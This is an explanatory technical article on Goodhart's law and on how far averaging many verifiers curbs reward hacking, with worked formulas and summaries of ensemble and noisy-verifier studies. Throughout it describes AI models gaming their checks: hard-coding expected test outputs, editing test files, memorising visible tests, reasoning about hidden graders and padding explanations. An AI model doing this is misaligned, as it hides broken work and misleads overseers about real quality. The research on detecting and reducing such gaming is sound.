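# Which Goodhart failures averaging over many verifiers can reduce

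## Verifiers, averages and the four types of Goodhart failure

A verifier is any program, learned model or person that scores an AI system's outputs for use in selection or training. Examples include a test suite that runs a piece of code and a language model that grades essays. Developers can rarely observe the true quality of an output, so they use a verifier's score as a stand-in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons: human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and no simple algorithm captures properties such as truthfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the verifier is a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Some developers replace the people with another language model. For code and mathematics, they often use a program that checks the answer.

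Every proxy for a goal makes errors, and optimising hard against its score raises the score partly through those errors. Goodhart's law describes this pattern and is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the failure more exactly as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. Reward hacking is the form this failure takes in training, where the score rises while performance on the intended objective stays flat or gets worse.

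A common defence is to score each output with many verifiers (an ensemble) and optimise the mean. The idea is that if one verifier overrates long comments, averaging in the others' scores will reduce the effect of that error. How well this works depends on what kind of error the verifiers make and whether they share it.

### Scores, errors and the mean

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that reads dates in whatever style people type them. Three verifiers grade each draft from 0 to 10: a test suite and two language models that act as judges. Write $q(y)$ for the true quality of draft $y$ and $e_j(y)$ for the error of verifier $j$ on that draft. The score is then

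$$s_j(y) = q(y) + e_j(y),$$

and the mean over $J$ verifiers, which serves as the proxy, is

$$\bar{s}(y) = q(y) + \bar{e}(y).$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use nearly the same notation. They add a term for each judge's fixed leniency towards a given prompt, which can stay out here because it lifts every answer to that prompt equally and cannot change which answer wins. They also put all scores on a common scale first. (A pass rate and a grade out of ten do not average sensibly until someone has done that.)

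In the simplest version of the model, each verifier's error is the sum of a shared error $c$, which all verifiers make on the same draft, and an independent error $u_j$. The mean is then $\bar{s} = q + c + \bar{u}$. As $J$ grows, $\bar{u}$ shrinks towards zero but $c$ does not change.

A test suite and two judges score two drafts of a date function. Draft A deserves a 7 and gets 6, 8 and 7. Draft B deserves a 5 because it misreads two-digit years, but it gets 8, 7 and 9, since the test suite contains no two-digit years and both judges read the test report before they grade. Draft B therefore wins with a mean of 8 to Draft A's 7, although it is the worse draft. Its errors of +3, +2 and +4 consist of a shared error of +3 and independent errors of 0, −1 and +1, which cancel in the average. Averaging over three hundred judges who read the same report would not reduce the shared error.

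### Two ways of optimising the score

Best-of-K selection draws K outputs from an unchanged assistant and keeps the one with the highest mean score. The developer did this with drafts A and B, so K = 2. The overstatement is the selected output's score minus its true quality, here 8 − 5 = 3. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the assistant. The assistant produces drafts, the verifiers score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of draft more likely. The cycle then repeats with the altered model.

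Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller models. Under both methods, the scores given by the large reward model rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

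The methods differed in how far they moved the output distribution from its starting point, which Gao and colleagues measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-K the divergence is $\log K - (K-1)/K$, so even 60,000 draws give only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence for the same gain. But the two methods looked much more alike when true quality was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. Best-of-K is also far easier to analyse, so it is a reasonable first model of training, with one exception that arises with the causal type.

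### The four types

In 2017, Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave them formulas and subtypes. They write $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the metric, which correspond to $q$ and $\bar{s}$ above.

Regressional failure needs nothing more than noise:

$$M = G + \text{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

A draft with a very high score is probably good but probably also lucky, and a judge might have graded it lower on a second run. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality rises with the score at the rate $\text{Var}(G)/(\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\text{noise}))$. If quality has variance 4 across drafts and the noise has variance 1, a draft that scores 5 points above average is on average 4 points better. A developer who takes the score at face value overestimates the draft by 1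 point, but she should still pick it.

In extremal failure, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. One possible cause is model insufficiency, $M = G + G'$, where $G'$ (not a derivative) is what a simplified measure leaves out. This term is small where the data came from and large elsewhere. Suppose the judges learned from ordinary code, where more careful work tended to have more explanatory comments. An assistant in training gradually starts to comment on every line, and its score keeps rising long after the function has become hard to read.

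It can also come about through a change of regime:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so the usual relationship between its reading and damage no longer holds in a storm. For the date function, honest drafts may seldom score above 9.5. Most drafts that score higher could come from another process, such as copying the expected answers from the tests, and a 9.8 would then mean something quite different from an 8.

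Causal failure requires an action. Selecting among existing outputs is not enough; somebody has to change a variable, and the change cuts the link that made the metric informative. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to cut:

- The intervention can fall on a shared cause of goal and metric. General fluency in the programming language makes drafts both better and higher-scoring. Once training has made every draft fluent, the remaining differences in score come from leftover errors. The drafts have improved, but further optimisation buys little.
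- It can fall on an intermediary. Correct code produces the right outputs on the test inputs, and those outputs produce the score. An assistant that writes the expected outputs straight into the function gets the score without the correct code.
- It can fall on the metric itself, as when the assistant edits the test file so that every test passes.

Best-of-K can pick a draft that happens to contain hard-coded answers, but only reinforcement learning makes such drafts more common. Manheim and Garrabrant note that under pure selection, the same mistaken belief about causes shows up as regressional or extremal failure.

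Adversarial failure involves an agent with a goal of its own. In the version called Campbell's law, the designers' metric is $M_R = G_R + X$, where $G_R$ is quality and $X$ is the gap between score and quality. The agent knows that the designers will select on $M_R, so it first selects on $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, where $G_A$ is its own goal. This product is large for outputs that both serve that goal and score well above their quality. For example, an assistant might have a learned tendency to promote one company's paid date service. If it submits drafts that use the service and that the verifiers overrate, a developer who keeps the top-scoring drafts will keep ones that use the service.

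The cobra effect is another version, produced by incentives. British officials in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. In this version, the regulator adds its metric $M_R$ to the agent's existing goal $G_{A_0}$, so the agent's new goal is $G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$. The agent then raises $M_R$ through a cause the regulator overlooked. Reinforcement learning on a score looks much like this.

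In 2022 Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments, because their models were too weak for such strategies. Coding agents have since come closer to using them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "evaluator-aware patching" among these agents' behaviours, meaning that an agent reasons about hidden tests or how it will be graded while deciding on its final patch. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks and compares their pass rates on visible and held-out tests. The failures behind the gap between the two rates range from features that work individually but do not share state to agents that memorise the visible tests in a lookup table.

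*Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not prove reward hacking, since ordinary bugs can cause the same gap. It uses a separate monitor to look for copied test values before counting a solution as a cheat.

### Route and sharing

Whether averaging helps with an error depends on how the error comes to matter and whether the verifiers share it. The four types describe how an error comes to matter, but the type alone doesn't determine whether the error is shared, because each type can include both shared and unshared errors.

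| Type | Error of one verifier | Error of all verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | One judge's grade varies from run to run | A machine fault garbles the test report that every judge reads |
| Extremal | One judge overrates a comment on every line | All judges learned from similar code and overrate it together |
| Causal | The assistant adds a phrase that lifts one judge's grade | The assistant hard-codes outputs for tests on which every verifier relies |
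| Adversarial | The assistant exploits a quirk of one judge | The assistant finds an argument that persuades every judge |

Averaging shrinks the errors in the middle column of every row (with independent errors of equal size, the variance of the mean falls as 1/J) but doesn't reduce those in the right-hand column. Its effect therefore depends on whether verifiers share an error, not on the route by which the error arose. Averaging helps mainly with regressional failure because regressional errors are the most likely to be independent. A draft that gets a lucky score in one grading run is unlikely to get the same luck in another, but two judges that learned from similar data are likely to misjudge the same strange draft.

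Search makes this worse because it favors drafts that the verifiers overrate together, since errors that cancel don't raise a draft's mean score. This is a tendency, though, and if verifiers extrapolated in quite different directions, averaging would help with extremal failure as well.

Measurements so far suggest that verifiers share many of their errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gave wrong programs to three judges, two Qwen models and one Gemma model, which accepted 44.5%, 25.7% and 60.0% of them. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong program about 7% of the time. They did so 16.4% of the time, 2.38 times as often. Some overlap is expected because two of the judges belong to the same model family, but a panel assembled from available models will often include related models too.

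If best-of-K draws ten independent drafts and all are wrong, the chance that at least one wins all three votes is about 83%. With independent judges it would still be about 51%, so even full independence would only have slowed the search for a wrong draft that wins all three votes.

Experiments with reward models support the same conclusion. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments, in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, partly because their members shared errors. It also reports that when judges share a doubt, the model trained on their scores learns to refuse, and that using a jury of judges does not remove the doubt.

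Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify the verifiers' shared error from their scores without an outside measure of quality or some further assumption. For example, three grades of 8 fit a draft of quality 8 with no shared error and a draft of quality 5 with a shared error of 3 equally well.

### Disputes over the taxonomy

The four types overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant write that they "often occur together". Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of both extremal and causal failure. The failure is extremal if longer answers really are better up to a point and the reward model extrapolates beyond it. It is causal if informativeness produces both length and quality, so that padding an answer adds only length. A developer who sees only long answers with high scores cannot tell the extremal failure from the causal one. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) takes the causal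 view, tracing reward hacking in reasoning systems to features that influence both the reasoning a model generates and the score it gets.

*The Verification Horizon* describes a case that is even harder to classify. An agent working on Carbon, a date library, noted that the visible tests expected a particular kind of calendar arithmetic and added a branch to its code to match them. This looks like intervention on an intermediary, but it might also count as adversarial, depending on how much one reads into the agent's reasoning about the tests.

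The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial type is very broad and is defined in terms of agents, while the other types are defined in terms of statistics. Its author largely accepted this mismatch, doubting that any single formalism would cover everything. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial type as the least clear, and that failures with several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, the bottom row of the table repeats the failures in the rows above it, with an agent steering them. The row is still useful because such an agent may deliberately look for errors that the verifiers share.

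Wang and colleagues sort the same failures by what the model exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment around it. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts them by which part of a causal diagram someone got wrong. Causal failure is a mistake about structure, and extremal failure is a mistake about function. Surprisingly, regressional failure is not classed as a mistake about randomness, because Mateusz reads its "noise" as a direct path from the action to the measurement that bypasses the target. An optimiser can exploit such a path, and several verifiers could easily share it.

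The sharpest disagreement is over whether regressional failure is a Goodhart failure at all. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that it is not. If height predicts basketball skill imperfectly, picking the tallest person will not find the best player, but taller people are still better on average, and selecting on height has not made it a worse measure. This is correct when the noise is normally distributed, and Gao and colleagues point out that if such noise were the only problem, true quality would never fall as the proxy rises. In their experiments it did fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal failure. In the discussion of the forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of them acknowledged that only some regressional failure can be separated out cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

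Noise may still account for much of what optimisation loses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter model as the measure of true quality and much smaller proxies. They found that the gain grows with the square root of either the divergence from the original model or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. The fit was close (R² of 97% to 99%), and they liken the process to choosing among normally distributed candidates using noisy feedback. In that picture, too little information makes quality level off but does not by itself explain a decline.

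Noise can do more harm than that when its tail is heavy, meaning that very large errors, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the case benign when quality has a heavier tail than the error, because optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to quality's, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring outputs falls to zero (weak Goodhart) and can turn negative (strong Goodhart), in which case more optimisation lowers quality. These results hold for particular families of distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the usual assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both had light tails, dependence did not change the kind of failure, but with a heavy-tailed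 error they constructed a case in which overoptimisation occurs. The basketball argument therefore applies to a judge whose grades vary by a point, but not to a scoring program that very rarely gives nonsense an enormous score.

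## Independent noise: calculating what the average removes

If a developer knows how large her verifiers' errors are and how strongly those errors correlate, she can calculate in advance how much averaging will help and the expected quality of the draft she ends up with.

### The variance of the mean

Suppose each verifier's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ across the drafts for one prompt, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors of two verifiers. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. With $J$ verifiers there are $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances, which average $\rho\sigma^2$. The mean is the sum divided by $J$, and this division shrinks the variance by $J^2$:

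$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

Afrin and Shihab compare the formula to the design effect in survey sampling, where ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers. If the errors are independent, the variance is $\sigma^2/J$, which goes to zero as the number of verifiers grows. If they are positively correlated, the variance falls only towards a limit of $\rho\sigma^2$, which is the variance of the shared error $c$.

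The first few verifiers provide most of the reduction in error variance. At a correlation of 0.391, averaging three verifiers leaves 59% of a single verifier's error variance, nine leave 46%, and infinitely many leave 39%. Nine such verifiers are as accurate as 2.2 independent ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a similar figure of "about two effective votes" for a panel of nine frontier judges.

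The formula assumes all verifiers are about equally noisy. If they are not, an extra verifier can make the mean worse. Adding a verifier with error variance 4 to one with variance 1 gives a plain mean with variance (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, even if their errors are independent. Giving the less noisy verifier a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2 would reduce the variance to 0.8.

### Picking the best of 32

Suppose the assistant writes 32 drafts of the date function and the developer keeps the one with the highest mean score. Suppose also that quality and each verifier's error are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the mean's error has variance $v$, the mean score has variance $1+v$. The largest of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.07 on average, so the winning score averages about $2.07\sqrt{1+v}$.

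Only part of that score is quality. By the rate that Gao and colleagues give for normal noise, quality accounts for a share $1/(1+v)$ and error for the rest:

$$\text{quality of the pick} = \frac{2.07}{\sqrt{1+v}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{2.07\,v}{\sqrt{1+v}}.$$

With one verifier, $v = 1$ and the winning score is about 2.93, half of it quality and half luck. This is regressional failure, because choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors, even though the verifier is unbiased and no draft exploits it.

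| Verifiers | Variance of the mean's error | True quality of the pick | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Nine, independent | 0.111 | 1.96 | 0.22 |
| Nine, correlated at 0.391 | 0.459 | 1.71 | 0.79 |
| Infinitely many, correlated at 0.391 | 0.391 | 1.76 | 0.69 |

A perfect verifier would pick a draft of quality 2.07, and a single verifier's pick falls short of that by 0.61. Averaging nine independent verifiers recovers most of this loss, but averaging nine with a correlation of 0.391 recovers only 0.25. Adding infinitely many more at that correlation would gain less than another 0.05. Three independent verifiers would do better than any number of these correlated ones, with a pick of quality 1.79. So a developer who already has nine should look for verifiers that make different mistakes. Cutting the correlation to 0.2 would raise the pick's quality to 1.82 while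 still using nine.

Averaging reduces overstatement much more than it raises quality. Going from one verifier to nine correlated ones cuts the overstatement by 0.67 and improves the draft by 0.25. If the developer only wants a good draft, she could keep one verifier and ask for 80 drafts, which gives a pick of quality 1.72 with 80 gradings instead of 288. But the score would then overstate the pick's quality by 1.72, which is a serious problem if she uses the score to decide whether the function is ready to ship.

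In this model, searching more drafts does not make the pick worse. With 1,000 drafts and one verifier, the pick's quality and its overstatement both rise to about 2.29.

The calculation also assumes that a draft's error does not depend on its quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi give the rule for normal errors that do. If quality has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, each extra point of score corresponds on average to $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$ extra points of quality. Suppose the nine correlated verifiers score bad drafts too high and good ones too low, so that $c = -0.2$. An extra point of score then corresponds to 0.76 points of quality, up from 0.69. But the scores also bunch together, which makes good drafts harder to tell from bad ones, and the highest-scoring of 32 drafts has a quality of 1.61 instead of 1.71.

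### A bound on what search can exploit

Real errors are rarely exactly normal, and a developer may want a guarantee that does not depend on the distribution of quality. Afrin and Shihab prove one for the expected overstatement of the best of $K$ drafts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \bar{b} + \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

Here $\bar{b}$ is the verifiers' average leniency towards the prompt.

The proof is short. Leniency aside, the pick's error cannot exceed the largest error among the $K$ drafts. For any positive number $\lambda$, the exponential of $\lambda$ times the largest error is at most the sum of the same exponentials over all $K$ drafts. The main assumption is that each of those exponentials has an expected value of at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

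$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \bar{e}_k\right] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2},$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The pick can also be worse than the best draft in the batch, by at most twice this amount on average, since the verifiers may have overrated the one and underrated the other.

The assumption, called sub-Gaussianity, is that the errors of any weighted combination of the verifiers have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a given variance, which is $v$ for the plain mean. The errors of different drafts need not be independent. Measuring the variance of past errors is not enough to establish the assumption, because a sample with a small variance can still come from a distribution with rare, enormous errors.

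For 32 drafts, $\sqrt{2\log 32}$ is 2.63, so the bound is 2.63 for one verifier and 1.78 for nine correlated verifiers. The actual overstatements in the worked example are 1.46 and 0.79. The bound is loose because the proof treats the chosen draft as if it had the largest error, whereas a winning draft usually owes part of its score to quality. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of drafts, with 50,000 prompts each. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of the bound on that loss.

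The bound is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting a number. It grows only with the square root of $\log K$, so going from 32 drafts to 1,024 raises it by 41%. An ensemble that halves the error variance would cancel that increase, letting a developer square the number of drafts without raising the bound.

Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that choose each new draft using earlier scores, but only if the tail assumption still holds given all earlier drafts and scores. A search that has found what the verifiers overrate will violate that assumption. They say the result does not cover training in which the assistant changes and the assumption fails.

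They also tried to replace the assumption with a guarantee estimated from data. On school mathematics problems, they had 80 pairs of answers. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. A useful guarantee would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

### Measured gains from averaging

The same paper contains a test with real judges. Afrin and Shihab had SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, write 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They scored the answers with every possible panel drawn from five judges, 31 in all, and set aside 120 problems for the final comparison.

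With centred scores, the panel of five overstated its picks by 0.107 less than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). Quality, measured as the share of picks with a correct final answer, rose by only 0.028 (0.003 to 0.058), or about three more solved problems in 120. In the worked example, too, overstatement fell more than quality rose.

Afrin and Shihab also compared the mean with five other ways of using the judges, and none clearly beat it on quality. With all 32 answers available, 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 of them. The best single judge, which they had chosen on other problems, picked correctly for 9, and CARE, a method meant to model the judges' common influences, did so for 11. Taking the lowest score, subtracting a penalty for disagreement, and weighting the judges by their error covariance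 each reached 13. Differences of one to three problems are well within chance. The rules did differ in how much they overstated their picks. The best single judge overstated its picks by 0.104 more than the mean did, and covariance weighting was the only alternative that did no worse than the mean.

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from optimising the weights. If all judges are equally noisy and their errors are equally correlated across every pair, the plain mean already has the lowest variance of any weighted average. Other weights can help only to the extent that the judges differ in these respects, and the developer has to estimate those differences from limited data. The test is narrow, though, with a single task and a model that got only 3% of its answers right.

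*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger gains in an older experiment, which followed Gao and colleagues' design using openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true quality, and five much smaller reward models learned from its preferences between pairs of answers. The five trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. In a second version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

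They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with the average result from using one of the five models alone, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. The variance formula implies a larger gain with more noise, as long as much of the extra error differs between the models.

With flipped labels, however, using the mean still led to over-optimisation, and true quality rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. Using the lowest of the five scores prevented the fall, as did subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. Coste and colleagues point out that one model can raise the mean by overrating an answer even when the other four are right. The five models had also learned from the same wrong labels, so they probably shared some errors. Afrin and Shihab saw no clear advantage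 for the lowest score, but they searched 32 answers rather than 12,500, which leaves the rules much less room to differ.

Reinforcement learning was harder to protect, since even the two cautious rules needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to stop the decline. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty did not noticeably reduce quality. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large and lost a good deal of quality. The small reward models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

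### Noise that training averages by itself

In best-of-K selection, each draft usually gets one grading, so a random error by a verifier can decide the result. Reinforcement learning combines many small updates, each based on new gradings, so noise that changes from one grading to the next partly cancels during training, even with a single verifier.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives a simple case in which this can be calculated. The paper uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

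With probability $p$, Plesner and colleagues inverted all test results for all answers in a group. That turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A.$$

If a fifth of the groups are inverted, the signal is 60% of its clean size and still points the right way. A single group may push the model in the wrong direction, but over 100 similar groups with independent flips the average push is about 0.6 of the clean one, give or take 0.08. (GRPO also limits the size of individual updates, which makes the real relationship less tidy.)

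Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems and evaluated it with correct tests on 90 others. Its average score late in training was 0.890 without noise. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. However, the intervals are wide. At 20% noise, the difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the result does not establish a safe noise level.

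Flips that affected individual answers lowered the score more than flips that affected whole groups, because they change which answers in a group look best. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with group flips and 0.900 without noise. The 0.864 comes from only two runs. Averaging over verifiers reduces this kind of noise. If three verifiers each misjudge 10% of answers independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%.

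The same reasoning covers verifiers that err more in one direction than the other. If a verifier randomly accepts wrong answers at rate $a$ and rejects correct ones at rate $b$, the difference in expected reward between a correct and a wrong answer is multiplied by $1-a-b$. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but they list exceptions. In one study, the model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although a factor of 0.4 should only have slowed its progress. In another, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, under a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Noise that would eventually average out can still reduce performance if training ends first.

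An error fixed to an output does not cancel in this way. The verifier makes the same mistake each time it scores that kind of answer, and if the mistake raises the score, training makes that kind of answer more common. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors systematic and compare them with random ones. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where the correct answer is always known, and added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. With the error-free verifier, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

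Random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. Systematic errors that accepted wrong answers had lasting effects. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the correct one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. By then almost every answer earned the full reward, so the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off too low.

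In another version, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly, so accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of answers that contain the word. If those answers tend to be better than average, rewarding the word does limited harm, but if they tend to be worse and are already common at the start, the model unlearns the task.

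Systematic errors that wrongly rejected correct answers were much less harmful. One verifier rejected every answer in English, including the correct ones, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. The overall error rate at the start was therefore a poor guide to the damage. Egashira and colleagues also restricted the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the correct answer. It made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse.

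*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a different task. A model explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing features of that request. The rules covered 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to compute which features decided each case. Random mistakes in reading the model's citations only diluted the training signal. But a verifier that checked whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision could not detect unnecessary ones, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features where three were enough. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

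For an ensemble, it is useful to split a verifier's independent error in two. One part is a quirk that the verifier repeats whenever it sees the draft, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the other is noise that is new on every run, with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If $J$ verifiers each grade a draft $R$ times, the mean's error has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{JR}.$$

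Running one judge many times reduces only the last term, run-to-run noise. Suppose a total variance of 1 consists of 0.391 for the shared error, 0.309 for the judge's own quirks and 0.3 for run-to-run noise. Nine runs of the same judge reduce the variance to 0.73, and the top-scoring draft of 32 has quality 1.57. One run each of nine judges costs about the same, but reduces the variance to 0.46 and raises the quality to 1.71. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates already average out much of the run-to-run noise, so the main reason to use several verifiers there is to reduce the effect of each one's quirks.

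GRPO can undo that dilution on hard problems. Suppose that nine verifiers grade four answers and one verifier wrongly accepts any answer containing "python". All four answers are wrong, and one contains the word. The mean rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1/9. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the last answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would get from the faulty verifier alone. If one of the other three answers is correct, the "python" answer gets an advantage of −0.40 with averaging, whereas the faulty verifier alone would give it +1. An ensemble may therefore offer the least protection early in training and on the hardest problems, where correct answers are scarce. Variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation keep the advantage small.

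This follows from the arithmetic, but there is little direct evidence on how much it matters. Gupta and Joshi list methods for combining correlated judges among the defences that nobody has yet tested in reinforcement learning.

### When a single error can be enormous

All the calculations so far treat very large errors as extremely rare. A common model for heavy-tailed errors is a power law, in which the probability of an error above $x$ is about $Cx^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$. The number $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail.

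Suppose $J$ verifiers have independent errors of this kind. Their mean error exceeds $x$ when the sum of the errors exceeds $Jx$. With a power law, the likeliest way for that to happen is that one verifier makes a single error of about $Jx$ while the others are unremarkable. Any of the $J$ verifiers could be the one, so

$$P(\bar{e} > x) \approx J \cdot C(Jx)^{-\alpha} = J^{1-\alpha}\,Cx^{-\alpha}.$$

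Averaging over $J$ verifiers multiplies the tail probability by $J^{1-\alpha}$ and leaves the exponent of $x$ unchanged. Suppose $\alpha = 3$ and each verifier overrates one draft in 10,000 by more than 10 points. If nine verifiers overrate a draft by more than 10 points on average, it is most likely because one of them overrated it by about 90. An error that large is 729 times rarer than an error of 10, but any of the nine could make it, so averaging reduces the risk by a factor of 81, to about one draft in 810,000. With $\alpha = 2$ the factor is only 9. With $\alpha = 1$ averaging gives no protection, and below 1 it makes large errors in the mean more likely.

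If the errors are normal, averaging over nine verifiers raises the tail probability roughly to the ninth power, so a chance of one in a thousand becomes about one in $10^{27}$. If they follow a power law with $\alpha = 3$, nine verifiers let a developer search only about 81 times as many drafts before she is as likely to meet an enormous error as she would be with one verifier. With power-law errors and light-tailed quality, a long enough search will still end with a draft that won because of an extreme error and is probably no better than average.

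*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the difference between weak and strong Goodhart to the shape of the error's tail when the error is independent of quality. Even with normal errors, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring options falls to zero, though extremely slowly.

For power-law errors, they offer a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If a measure correlates at 0.9 with the goal, using it to select anything narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so averaging nine independent verifiers divides it by three, provided the errors have a finite variance. If each of the nine correlates at 0.9 with quality,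 averaging them would lower the limit from 49% to about 16%. Best-of-32 selection keeps the top 3%, which is still narrower than that limit.

Exponential errors lie between the normal and power-law cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with an exponential distribution. Above a certain score, further selection makes no difference to expected quality. If the error averages 0.2, expected quality levels off at about 0.81. The tail of a mean of nine such errors falls off about nine times as fast, so expected quality levels off near 0.98 instead.

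Heavy tails also weaken a standard safeguard in reinforcement learning, the penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), as Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise it, shows that if scores have a heavy tail, some model always combines an arbitrarily high score with a low penalty and low true quality. To see why, suppose a new model behaves like the original except that, with a small probability $w$, it produces one of the original's rare drafts that score above a huge threshold $t$. Its average score rises by at least about $wt$. The divergence is at most $w\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the original's probability of producing such a draft. For a power law, this is about $w\alpha\log t$.

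With $\alpha = 3$, $t$ equal to one million and $w$ equal to one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 1,000 points with a divergence of about 0.04 nats. True quality hardly changes, because 999 drafts in 1,000 come from the original model. Averaging over nine independent verifiers makes the overrated drafts 81 times rarer, but this adds less than 0.005 nats to the divergence, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of their rarity.

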